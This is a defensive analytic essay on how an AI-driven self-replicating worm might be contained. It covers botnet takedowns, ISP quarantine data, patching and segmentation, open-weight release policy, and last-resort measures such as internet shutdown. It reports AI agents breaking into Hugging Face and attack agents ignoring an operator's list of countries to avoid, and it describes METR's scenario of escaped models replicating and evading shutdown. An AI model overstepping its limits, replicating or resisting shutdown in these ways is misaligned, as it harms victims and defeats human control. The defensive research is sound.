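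The operation to remove the PlugX malware shows how long the legal and technical work can take. Hackers working for the Chinese state used PlugX for spying, and the version removed in this operation also copied itself to USB sticks. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found its control server in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The FBI tested PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, then sent it to infected computers in the United States. The Justice Department needed nine warrants, and the last expired on January 3, 2025, 16 months after Sekoia found the server.

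A cleaned machine can be infected again. The KV botnet consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates. The FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers' connections to the botnet, but the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* says that restarting a router would undo the protection and leave it open to reinfection. The FBI urged owners to replace the routers.

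In the Raptor Train case, the FBI sent commands that disabled the malware on routers, cameras and other home devices. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. The attack failed, but defenders can't assume that a botnet's operators will let police dismantle it without interfering.

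All five of these operations relied on the infected machines accepting remote commands or updates. An AI worm that needs no orders may have no update server to seize and no delete command to send. Copies of the Toronto worm exchange passwords and requests to the model, but one copy wouldn't necessarily uninstall itself if another copy sent it a command to do so.

Police could also send commands to the infected machine rather than to the malware. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI sent commands to TP-Link routers whose settings Russian military intelligence had changed. The commands restored the settings and blocked the hackers' original means of access. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the operation reached thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge.

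Operation Masquerade dealt with known flaws in one manufacturer's routers, and the FBI could test its commands on the affected models first. An AI worm could enter many kinds of machine through different flaws, and police would need a tested method for each. They also couldn't reach most home PCs directly, because home routers block incoming connections from police as well as from worms.

When defenders can't delete malware themselves, they have to rely on other people to clean up. On August 31, 2026, defenders took over Sality, the peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues had found so hard to isolate in 2012. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) says the operation cut off more than 15,000 infected machines from their operator, but it left the malware in place (Securonix, 2026). The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says the Shadowserver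 Foundation is now working with internet providers and computer emergency teams to find and warn the machines' owners.

### Quarantine by internet providers

Internet providers can disconnect customers with infected devices as well as warn them. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works against Mirai. It found that about 87% of infected addresses were in the networks of home broadband providers, so those companies are well placed to help.

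The team worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. When the provider learned of an infection, it could place the customer in a "walled garden", which blocked almost everything except 41 approved domains, including webmail, online banking and security tools. Anyone who tried to visit another website saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by reporting what they had done to remove the infection, ask the provider's staff for help, or wait 30 days. Customers quarantined repeatedly within 30 days lost the right to release themselves.

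Between November 2017 and April 2018, the team randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no warning for 14 days. It counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared over the next three weeks.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
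| No warning | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly sped up the clean-up, but the sample was only 40 customers, so the true 14-day clean-up rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The provider had earlier quarantined 97 customers with a less helpful message, and 88% of them were clean after 14 days. Email alone made no measurable difference, and only half of the interviewed customers who were sent just an email remembered receiving it.

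The cleanup rate without a warning was probably high largely because Mirai usually stays only in a device's memory, so unplugging or restarting the device removes it. Infections lasted longer on the provider's business network, where the median was 198 hours, perhaps because businesses leave their equipment on. An AI worm might survive a restart, in which case far fewer unwarned owners would get rid of it than these figures suggest.

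Restarting a device doesn't fix the vulnerability that let Mirai infect it. In the team's laboratory, restarting removed the malware from all seven test devices, but six were reinfected, on average two to 47 minutes after reconnecting. Yet only five of the 97 customers in the earlier group showed signs of Mirai again over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain why reinfection was rarer among customers than in the laboratory. Some customers had changed passwords, reset their routers or disconnected devices, but the unwarned customers also had few reinfections.

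Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on a PC, which can't clean an infected camera. About four in ten said they had disconnected a device. That works, but owners would be less willing to leave a gaming PC or an office server unplugged than a camera.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider, and other people get most of the benefit. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and 22 of the 137 told the provider they couldn't work. Six threatened to cancel their contracts. The walled garden was sometimes full, and the provider then sent only an email, which seemed to have no effect in the experiment. An AI worm could fill such a system much faster than Mirai did.

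### Removal through updates

Software companies can reach far more computers than police or a single internet provider can. Since January 2005, Microsoft has distributed a malware removal tool through Windows updates, normally once a month. The company reported in 2006 that the tool had run on at least 270 million computers in 15 months and removed malware from 5.7 million of them. Owners who had turned on automatic updates didn't need to know their computers were infected.

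A monthly tool would be too slow for an outbreak that doubles every two days, but companies can move faster in an emergency. In July 2019, two days after a researcher disclosed a flaw in Zoom's video-call software, Apple removed a hidden web server that Zoom had installed on Macs, without owners having to do anything. This was easier than removing a worm would be, because Apple knew exactly which program to remove and the program wasn't trying to reinfect the computer.

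To remove an AI worm, a company would first need a copy of it and a reliable way to recognise others. The attack code might differ between machines, while the model's weights might be the same on all of them. But anyone who had downloaded the same open-weight model for their own use would have an identical file, so finding that file would not prove that a computer was infected. A tool that deleted every copy would also remove the model from computers that did not have the worm.

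Updates also don't reach every machine. Malware can switch them off, as Conficker did, and many cheap Android devices and old routers no longer receive any. On other machines, an update could both remove the worm and fix the vulnerability it used, but the worm might still get back in with a stolen password.

### Clean-up programs that spread by themselves

If neither police nor software companies can reach a machine, a clean-up program could in theory get in the same way the worm did. Somebody tried this in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows, by releasing a second worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine.

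Welchia removed another worm but caused serious disruption itself. It searched for computers by sending so many test messages that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it shut down a State Department system for checking visa applicants. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, long after these disruptions.

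In *Import AI 467* (August 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that people might need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He was responding to the Toronto worm and didn't say how the agents would gain access to machines. The idea is much less troubling if they run only on machines whose owners have agreed to install them. Such agents could find weaknesses and watch for infections, but they would be missing from many of the neglected machines where a worm survives longest.

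Agents that entered other people's computers without permission would usually be illegal, even if they were meant to help. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access. A US court can authorise the FBI to remove malware, but the court's authority doesn't cover a program that copies itself into other countries. It would also be unclear who should pay if the program disabled a hospital computer.

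Testing is the hardest safety problem. The FBI tried its commands on the affected router models before sending them out, but nobody could test every action of an agent that worked out a new approach for each machine. The agents could also be hard to recall, as the Toronto researchers found when they missed one copy of their own worm. Friendly agents would also make the hostile worm harder to spot if they were scanning the same networks and trying to break into the same machines.

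A self-spreading clean-up program might not catch up with the worm. If it starts with one copy when the worm has 1,000, and both double every two days, the worm will have 1,000 times as many copies until one of them begins to run short of targets. Defenders could start with many copies, but if they already have access to that many machines, they could clean them directly.

### How the measured times compare

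The police removals took far longer than 2.9 days. Germany's Emotet removal came three months after the takeover, though the delay was partly deliberate, and the PlugX warrants ran for almost five months. Apple's update shows that a software company can act in two days, but only when it already knows what to remove. Of the methods researchers have measured on infected household devices, provider quarantine comes closest to 2.9 days.

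Containment depends on the average clean-up time, which is longer than the 26-hour median. Linear interpolation between the published clean-up rates gives an average of about 2.9 days of infection in the first two weeks for quarantined customers and six days for those who received no warning. If the 8% of quarantined customers who were still infected after two weeks stayed infected for another month, the average for all quarantined customers would rise to 5.3 days. These figures exclude any time the devices were infected before the provider acted.

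Quarantine can be quicker than cleaning. As soon as the provider isolates a device in a walled garden, it can't attack other households, even if it remains infected. Self-release weakens this protection because a customer can leave the walled garden without fixing anything.

The provider's larger problem was finding the infections. It relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, which on a typical day listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers saw by other means. The researchers' best source was a set of about 300,000 unused internet addresses, which Mirai hit often because it tries addresses at random. An AI worm that attacked mainly other machines on the same network would hit them much less often.

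Suppose a provider isolates some infected machines after one day and keeps them isolated until they are clean, while the rest stay infected and connected for six days. If it finds a tenth of the machines, the average time a machine is both infected and connected is 5.5 days. To lower that average to 2.9 days, the provider would have to find about 62% of them. If the machines it missed stayed infected for 30 days instead of six, it would have to find 93%.

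The result also depends on how fast the worm spreads. If it doubled every four days, the limit would be 5.8 days, and finding a tenth of the machines would be just enough if the rest were clean after six days. If it doubled every day, the limit would be 1.4 days, and the provider would have to find 92% of infections within a day, even if owners removed the rest as quickly as they removed Mirai.

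## Could patching and network separation keep the spread small?

Slowing the worm in advance can give defenders more time to clean infected machines. Patching reduces the number of susceptible machines, and network separation limits how many others each infected machine can contact. For a worm that doubles every two days, halving the infection rate, K, would raise the average time allowed for cleaning from 2.9 days to 5.8. Lowering K far enough would contain the worm even if cleaning got no faster.

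### How many machines need protection?

Let R be the reproduction number before owners do anything special, and suppose they protect a share p of the susceptible machines, chosen at random. An infected machine that would have infected R others now infects only R(1 − p), because the rest are closed to it. The outbreak shrinks if this is below one, which means:

p > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. Owners must protect more than half of the susceptible machines if R is 2, and more than 80% if R is 5.

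The formula assumes that a protected machine is completely safe, which is doubtful because an AI worm can look for another hole. If a patch prevents only 70% of infections on the machines that have it, the reproduction number is R(1 − 0.7p), and owners need to patch many more machines.

| R before patching | Share to patch if patches always work | Share to patch if they prevent 70% of infections |
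|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% | More than 71% |
| 5 | More than 80% | Not achievable: R is still 1.5 with every machine patched |

Neglected machines also tend to be in the same badly run companies or schools. A country could protect 80% of its machines overall and still have networks where only 20% are protected. Inside one of those networks, a worm with a reproduction number of 5 when no machines are protected would have a reproduction number of 4.

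### Does patching work against a worm that can switch flaws?

Closing each security hole slows a worm like the Toronto one, but no single patch would end an outbreak the way registering one domain name nearly ended WannaCry. In that sense, the headline on Page's article about the worm, "You can't patch your way out of it," is true.

Suppose every machine has three holes, and a worm attacking it has a 10% chance per day of getting through each one. The worm then has a 27% chance per day of getting in. If the owner patches one hole, that chance falls to 19%, and K falls by about 30%. A worm with a reproduction number of 1.3 would drop to 0.9, so one widely installed patch could contain it even though every machine still had two holes. Against a worm with a reproduction number of 5, the same patch would only slow the spread.

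Software updates can't fix every weakness. Guan and colleagues gave their test machines two kinds: published software flaws, and mistakes such as default passwords or careless settings. Weighting each machine equally, the worm gained full control in 52% of attempts on the published flaws and 55% on the mistakes. An organisation that installed every update but never checked its settings would still be exposed to attacks on those mistakes.

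The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on newly published flaws. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on two Linux flaws that give full control to someone already inside a machine, and in 13 of 27 on the one flaw that lets an outsider in, which matters most for spreading. For the Linux flaws, the team had supplied a document containing public instructions for the attack. The test therefore shows that a small model can follow fresh instructions, and an owner who patches before anyone publishes such instructions would still be safe from this worm.

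Real attackers who use AI still rely on familiar weaknesses but work faster, so there is good reason to keep patching and to do it sooner. On December 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous break-ins by people using AI attack software. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools let attackers work faster and try more routes, but don't change which vulnerabilities they target.

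### How long do owners take to patch?

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and most figures on patching concern that list. The more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 breach report had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The credit-rating company Moody's reported a median of 87 days in October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

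These figures are hard to use in the formula because a company that has patched 99 of its 100 machines has not fully fixed the flaw, yet it has removed almost all of the worm's targets. The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

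If a worm that depends on one such flaw had a reproduction number of 2 when CISA listed the flaw, four weeks of patching would lower that number to 0.7 and contain the worm. If the number started at 5, it would fall only to 1.75 in that time, and the worm would keep spreading. Patching would eventually lower it to 0.45, when only 9% of vulnerable machines remained unpatched. But a worm that doubled every two days could grow about 16,000-fold in the first four weeks, so most of the patching has to happen before the outbreak starts. Other organisations are probably slower to patch than Qualys's customers, who pay to have their machines scanned.

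Organisations fixed more cases than ever, and the median time between detecting a case and fixing it stayed at nine days. But the number of cases linked to CISA's list grew much faster, from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells automated repair products, but its data do suggest that hiring a few more people wouldn't close the gap.

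Nobody publishes comparable figures for households. Windows PCs and phones install most updates automatically, so many homes may patch faster than companies, which often test updates first. Routers are a weaker point. In a 2024 survey by the British comparison site Broadband Genie, nearly nine in ten respondents said they had never updated their router's software, although some internet providers update it for them.

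### How soon do attackers use a new flaw?

Mandiant estimates that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a software flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. In 2024 they began an average of one day before the patch, and in 2025 seven days before it, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws by the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

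*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports more alarming figures from CrowdStrike. Within 48 hours, attackers had exploited 91% of the flaws that had public demonstration code, and in the fastest case they took 35 minutes.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws, and partly because a few attacks that start long before a patch can pull an average below zero while the median stays high. CrowdStrike's 91% presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks, since VulnCheck found only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published. An ordinary office can often wait to patch, but a worm's author would choose from the small group of flaws that attackers exploit quickly.

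An AI worm might increase the number of flaws that get exploited. Attackers probably ignore many flaws because exploiting them takes too much work for too little gain, and a worm running on stolen GPUs does that work for free. There was little sign of this by mid-2026. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

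One campaign from the end of August shows how little time owners may have to patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an operator who set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents used two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they ignored the list.

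The agents worked from a target list and the victims' machines didn't attack anyone else, so this was not a worm. But the model was a cheap open-weight one, and four days is less than half the nine-day median in Qualys's records.

Open-source developers often prepare a fix in private and announce the flaw only when the fix is ready, but even this private period is becoming less safe. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, although he knew only roughly what the flaw concerned. A rumour can now be enough for someone to find a flaw, so developers may have to shorten these private periods or tell fewer people.

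CISA responded to the faster attacks in June 2026 by ordering US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The deadline applies if a flaw is on a machine exposed to the internet, attackers are already using it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them control of the machine. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws met all four conditions, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects the three-day deadline to apply often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it. Agencies have until about December 7, 2026, to start working to the new deadlines, which don't bind companies or households.

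### Has AI sped up repairs?

There is much clearer evidence that AI has sped up finding software flaws than that it has sped up fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other people's software, and in May it said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. When Garrity checked, 126 of these had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those. Anthropic's public record listed 1,611 findings, more than 150 of which had passed their disclosure deadline without an update.

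Garrity concludes that the programme was overhyped. The large gap does show that finding flaws is now quicker than checking and fixing them, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain open. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, some developers fix flaws without requesting a catalogue entry, and a few months is a short time in which to check thousands of reports.

AI can write patches too. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, competing AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, all reviewed by people before submission. Both results are more than a year old, and current models could probably do better, but someone still has to accept each patch and check that it doesn't break anything.

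Many of the people who do this are overwhelmed. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that there are now more reports than people can handle, and that backlogs have forced some bug-report programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The number of published flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. CISA had added 324 flaws to its list in 2026 by November 27, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

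Faster repair could still favour defenders in the long run, because fixing a flaw before anyone attacks it protects every machine that installs the update. It doesn't help machines that no longer get updates, such as old routers, many cheap Android devices and some gaming PCs. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when roughly a third of Steam users still had it, although home users could sign up for another year of security updates. An AI model could find new flaws in unsupported products for as long as people kept using them, so their owners have to replace them or keep other machines from reaching them.

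### Dividing up a network

A flat network, like the one in Toronto, has no internal barriers, which is the worst case for defenders. Segmentation divides a network into parts separated by firewalls that allow only approved connections. A hospital could put its scanners in one segment and its office PCs in another, and allow the PCs to contact only the server that stores the images. Microsegmentation puts these barriers around individual machines or programs.

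Segmentation might not slow an AI worm much at first. Suppose an infected machine has time to attack 20 others before someone cleans it, and one in ten has a vulnerability the worm can always exploit. It infects about two others whether it is on a flat network of 1,000 machines or in a segment of 50, because both contain more machines than it has time to attack. But the segment has only about five vulnerable machines, compared with 100 on the flat network, so the worm runs out of targets much sooner.

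The fewer machines the worm infects in each segment, the more often it can cross between segments and still be contained. The reproduction number for whole segments is the number of machines infected in a typical segment multiplied by the average number of other segments that each of those machines infects. Defenders contain the outbreak when this number is below one. If the worm infects five machines per segment, that means fewer than one infected machine in five can spread it to another segment. In a company made up of networks like Toronto's, where the worm infected about 20 machines, the limit would be fewer than one in 20.

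Segmentation could also cut a worm off from its model. If a firewall blocks every path between an infected camera and the GPU machines that run the model, the worm can't generate new attacks from the camera, even against devices in the same segment. This would fail if that segment contained a captured GPU machine, which is a reason for organisations to keep GPU machines separate from devices that don't need them.

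Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation but did not test it, and few independent studies have measured its effect on any kind of attack. In 2022 the security company Bishop Fox reported that segmentation software stopped a simulated ransomware attack in about ten minutes, nearly four times as fast as detection tools alone. Illumio, which makes the software, commissioned the test.

The shipping company Maersk offers more persuasive evidence for separation, though it is only one case. In 2017 NotPetya wiped almost all of the company's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that store a network's accounts and permissions. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network.

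### Checking every request

Many company networks give a computer access to other machines simply because it is inside the network. With zero-trust access, when someone opens an application, a gateway checks who they are, whether their device is approved and in good condition, and whether they need that application for their work. If the checks pass, the gateway connects them to that application only, and it checks again at the next request. A captured machine therefore gets no automatic access to its neighbours.

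Requiring a physical security key as well as a password would help most against stolen passwords, which were the only way into five of the 33 Toronto machines. A password found on another machine wouldn't be enough to log in. CISA recommends logins of this kind, along with giving each account only the permissions it needs.

Zero-trust access can't stop everything that comes from an approved machine. A worm on an employee's laptop could try to use whatever applications the employee had open, or attack flaws in them. Old equipment often can't support the checks and needs its own network segment. Few households could run zero-trust access, but many home routers offer a guest network that keeps televisions and cameras separate from the family's computers.

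The devices that enforce these boundaries also have flaws. Espionage groups target routers and remote-access gateways, which usually can't run standard monitoring software, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded newly exploited flaws in products from most manufacturers of such equipment, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto. A worm that took over a firewall could change the rules meant to contain it, so an organisation that relies on segmentation has to patch its firewalls before its office PCs.

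## Which shared services and emergency measures would still be available?

Patching and network separation depend on the owners of millions of machines. Some organisations could act for many of those owners at once, though none controls the model an AI worm runs. They include sites that host open-weight models, makers of operating systems and graphics drivers, and internet providers.

AI companies' own emergency shutdown measures would be of little use. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could stop agents on OpenAI's servers, but not a copied model running on somebody's gaming PC.

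### Sites that host open weights

Most people who download open-weight models get them from Hugging Face or a similar site. These sites can delete a model, make users ask for permission to download it, and record who downloads it. If a worm fetched its weights from one of these sites, the records could help defenders find infected machines, much as a sinkhole does.

Hugging Face used this power in June 2022, when it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on offensive posts from the forum 4chan. People had already downloaded it, and copies remained available elsewhere. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating.

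Deleting a model from a site stops only new downloads from that site. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that authorities might still be able to step in if a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had copied them further. Even a developer that deleted its own model couldn't prove that no copies remained, because training leaves many copies on different machines. The largest open models take up about 1 TB, but the compressed 27-billion-weight model that might suit a worm takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a cheap USB stick.

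### Makers of operating systems and graphics drivers

Microsoft, Apple and Google can send updates to hundreds of millions of devices, including updates that let the built-in security software recognise a malicious program. They can also release patches for systems they no longer support. Microsoft did this for Windows XP within about a day of the start of the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, three years after ending support for it. Owners had to download the patch themselves, so it probably did little for neglected machines.

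Acting this fast is risky. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. A company deciding whether to rush out a removal tool for an AI worm would have to weigh the risk of a similar accident against the risk of letting the outbreak double again.

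Graphics card makers could also, in principle, slow down certain kinds of work, because programs use a card through its driver. NVIDIA tried this in February 2021 because it wanted gamers, not cryptocurrency miners, to buy its new RTX 3060. The card and its driver detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. A month later NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could run at full speed on the restricted cards.

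Limiting a worm's model this way would be harder. NVIDIA's limit targeted one well-known calculation and didn't apply to cards already sold. An emergency limit would have to cover cards people already own, and it would reach them only when they installed a new driver. It would also have to distinguish a worm's inference from everyone else's, since many games use AI models to sharpen the picture and many owners run language models on purpose. None of the published worm experiments tested a driver limit.

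### Internet providers

Besides quarantining infected customers, an internet provider can filter traffic across its whole network and update the routers it supplies. In November 2016, an attempt to recruit home routers into a Mirai botnet knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The company filtered the attack traffic and supplied new router software, which customers could get by restarting their routers.

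This worked quickly because the attack used one known route into a few router models. A filter has to match something the attacks have in common, and an AI worm that works out a different attack for each machine leaves less to match. Providers also can't see traffic between two devices in the same home or office, where much of the spread might happen.

The European Union's open-internet rules normally forbid providers to block traffic, but they allow it when needed to protect the security of the network and customers' devices, for as long as necessary. Coordinating providers is a bigger obstacle than the law. In the simulations of Code Red, the 40 best-connected providers all had to start filtering within two hours and use the same signature.

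### Restricting release, or giving defenders a head start

A developer has more control before it publishes a model, when it can still keep the weights private or let defenders use the model first. GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to compare these policies with immediate open release without safeguards. It asked them to assume that AI already enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months.

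Under open release, the median expert forecast a 41% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast a 15% chance. Both figures were at least three times what the same groups expected without the new AI ability.

Under the first alternative, the developer keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits, and protects it well enough to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker. The median respondent in each group expected this to lower the risk. Respondents thought it would mainly hold back less skilled attackers. Many worried that skilled attackers would steal the weights, remove the refusals, and sell exploits as a service.

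The other policy gives an unrestricted version to Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations that find flaws for a fee. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards. After four months, the developer publishes the weights. The median respondent in both groups again expected less risk than with immediate release, but several doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders have so much software to check and repair. Some thought that publishing the weights would cancel most of the benefit.

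Only 17 to 21 people took part in each wave of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how much either policy would help, with some expecting almost no effect. The results are therefore weak evidence that both policies help, and very little evidence of how much. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since supported the doubts about four months, because it found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

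GovAI's question is also only about using AI to write a worm like WannaCry, which wouldn't need to run a model afterwards. An AI worm needs the model's weights, so it can't run on a model that stays private and secure, even if a hacker could have learned from that model. Restricting new models would still leave attackers with existing ones, such as the 2025 open-weight model that the Toronto worm ran on.

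### Do open weights help defenders?

Restricting a model also takes it away from defenders, as GovAI points out. A hospital can use an open-weight model on its own computers to examine records of suspicious activity without sending them to an AI company. A security researcher can use one for work that a company's model might refuse, and it keeps working if the internet connection fails. Outsiders could run the Qwen replication tests only because Alibaba had published the models' weights.

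Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) expected AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only a little, because attackers already have the advantage. GovAI, however, finds it unclear how AI will change the balance between attack and defence, and therefore which release policy is best. Some of its respondents feared a "dangerous window of vulnerability" when a new ability first appears.

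That fear seems to me the wrong place to settle the argument for every model, since models differ in what they add.

 

Publishing another open model that hacks no better than those already available helps attackers little and may help defenders a lot. The case for delay is strongest for the first open model that can do something new, such as write elite exploits. The developer can't undo the release, and attackers can use the model immediately, while defenders still have to write, test and install patches.

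### Rules on open models in 2026

The main laws on advanced AI don't prohibit companies from publishing model weights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test for and reduce such risks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models.

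These laws target the largest models, which mostly don't fit on a consumer GPU. The EU presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. By that rule, a model with 27 billion weights would exceed the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models of 2025. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to recognise the danger first.

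The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would stop the developer from distributing the model, but a recall can't retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded.

Barnett wants governments to act earlier by limiting the training of dangerous models and keeping AI chips in monitored data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it afterwards, so governments would have far fewer sites to monitor during training. Barnett concedes that this approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

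### Shutting down the internet, and other last resorts

If all of this failed, a government might consider measures that harm everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide. The study assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the government's survival, a far greater danger than any worm in the published tests.

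| Option | What it would take | Main obstacle | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing internet routes | Control of nearly all the largest network providers at once | Most are probably outside the United States | Most of the internet becomes unreachable |
| Shutting down the top of the domain name system | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored records keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI may not need names | People lose access to websites and services |
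| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Action at hundreds of sites around the world | Too many other connections remain | Slow or broken links within and between countries |
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Buildings shield electronics, and nobody can test the effect beforehand | Widespread damage to power grids, and a risk of nuclear war |
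| AI tools that hunt the hostile AI or compete with it for computing power | AI that spreads by itself but stays under control | Nobody has built one | The tools could themselves get out of control |

Vermeer thinks it would be easier to shut down the internet through the domain name system than by physically disconnecting it, and that a complete physical disconnection is impossible. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and key groups of undersea cables would probably still disrupt most traffic. But a shutdown would only hinder or contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected machines and organise that work without the internet. Financial systems, public safety and industrial controls also depend on the internet.

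A single country can disconnect itself more easily. Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. A government could keep a worm out the same way if it acted before any machine inside its borders was infected.

A short network shutdown would gain little time against a worm that is already widespread. Suppose an outbreak doubles every two days even though owners clean a tenth of infected machines per day. If a three-day shutdown stopped all new infections and owners kept cleaning at the same rate, the number of infected machines would fall by about 27%. Once connections came back, it would return to its earlier level in less than a day. Cleaning would probably slow down during the shutdown, because patches and warnings travel over the same network.

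Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could run them on whole data centres while the hostile AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. But a tool under tight human control might be too limited to defeat the hostile AI, and one with more freedom might become a problem itself. Vermeer concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should try to prevent such a crisis and plan a joint response in advance.

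### Could anyone shut down agents that had spread widely?

The evaluation group METR had argued in November 2024 that authorities might find this impractical. In its scenario, a capable model escapes, or someone steals or publishes it. Its copies earn money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on more computing power. They run on many separate groups of machines, so finding one group doesn't lead investigators to the rest. METR was not prioritizing this scenario at the time, although it considered some of the abilities involved worth testing.

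A month earlier, Rohlf had judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term because no existing model could break into remote systems well enough. Rohlf also argued that large internet worms had become rare after the 2000s because software became harder to exploit, owners patched faster, defenders learned to respond together, and machines became less alike. The best flaws, Rohlf added, had become too valuable to spies and criminals to waste on a worm that was easy to detect.

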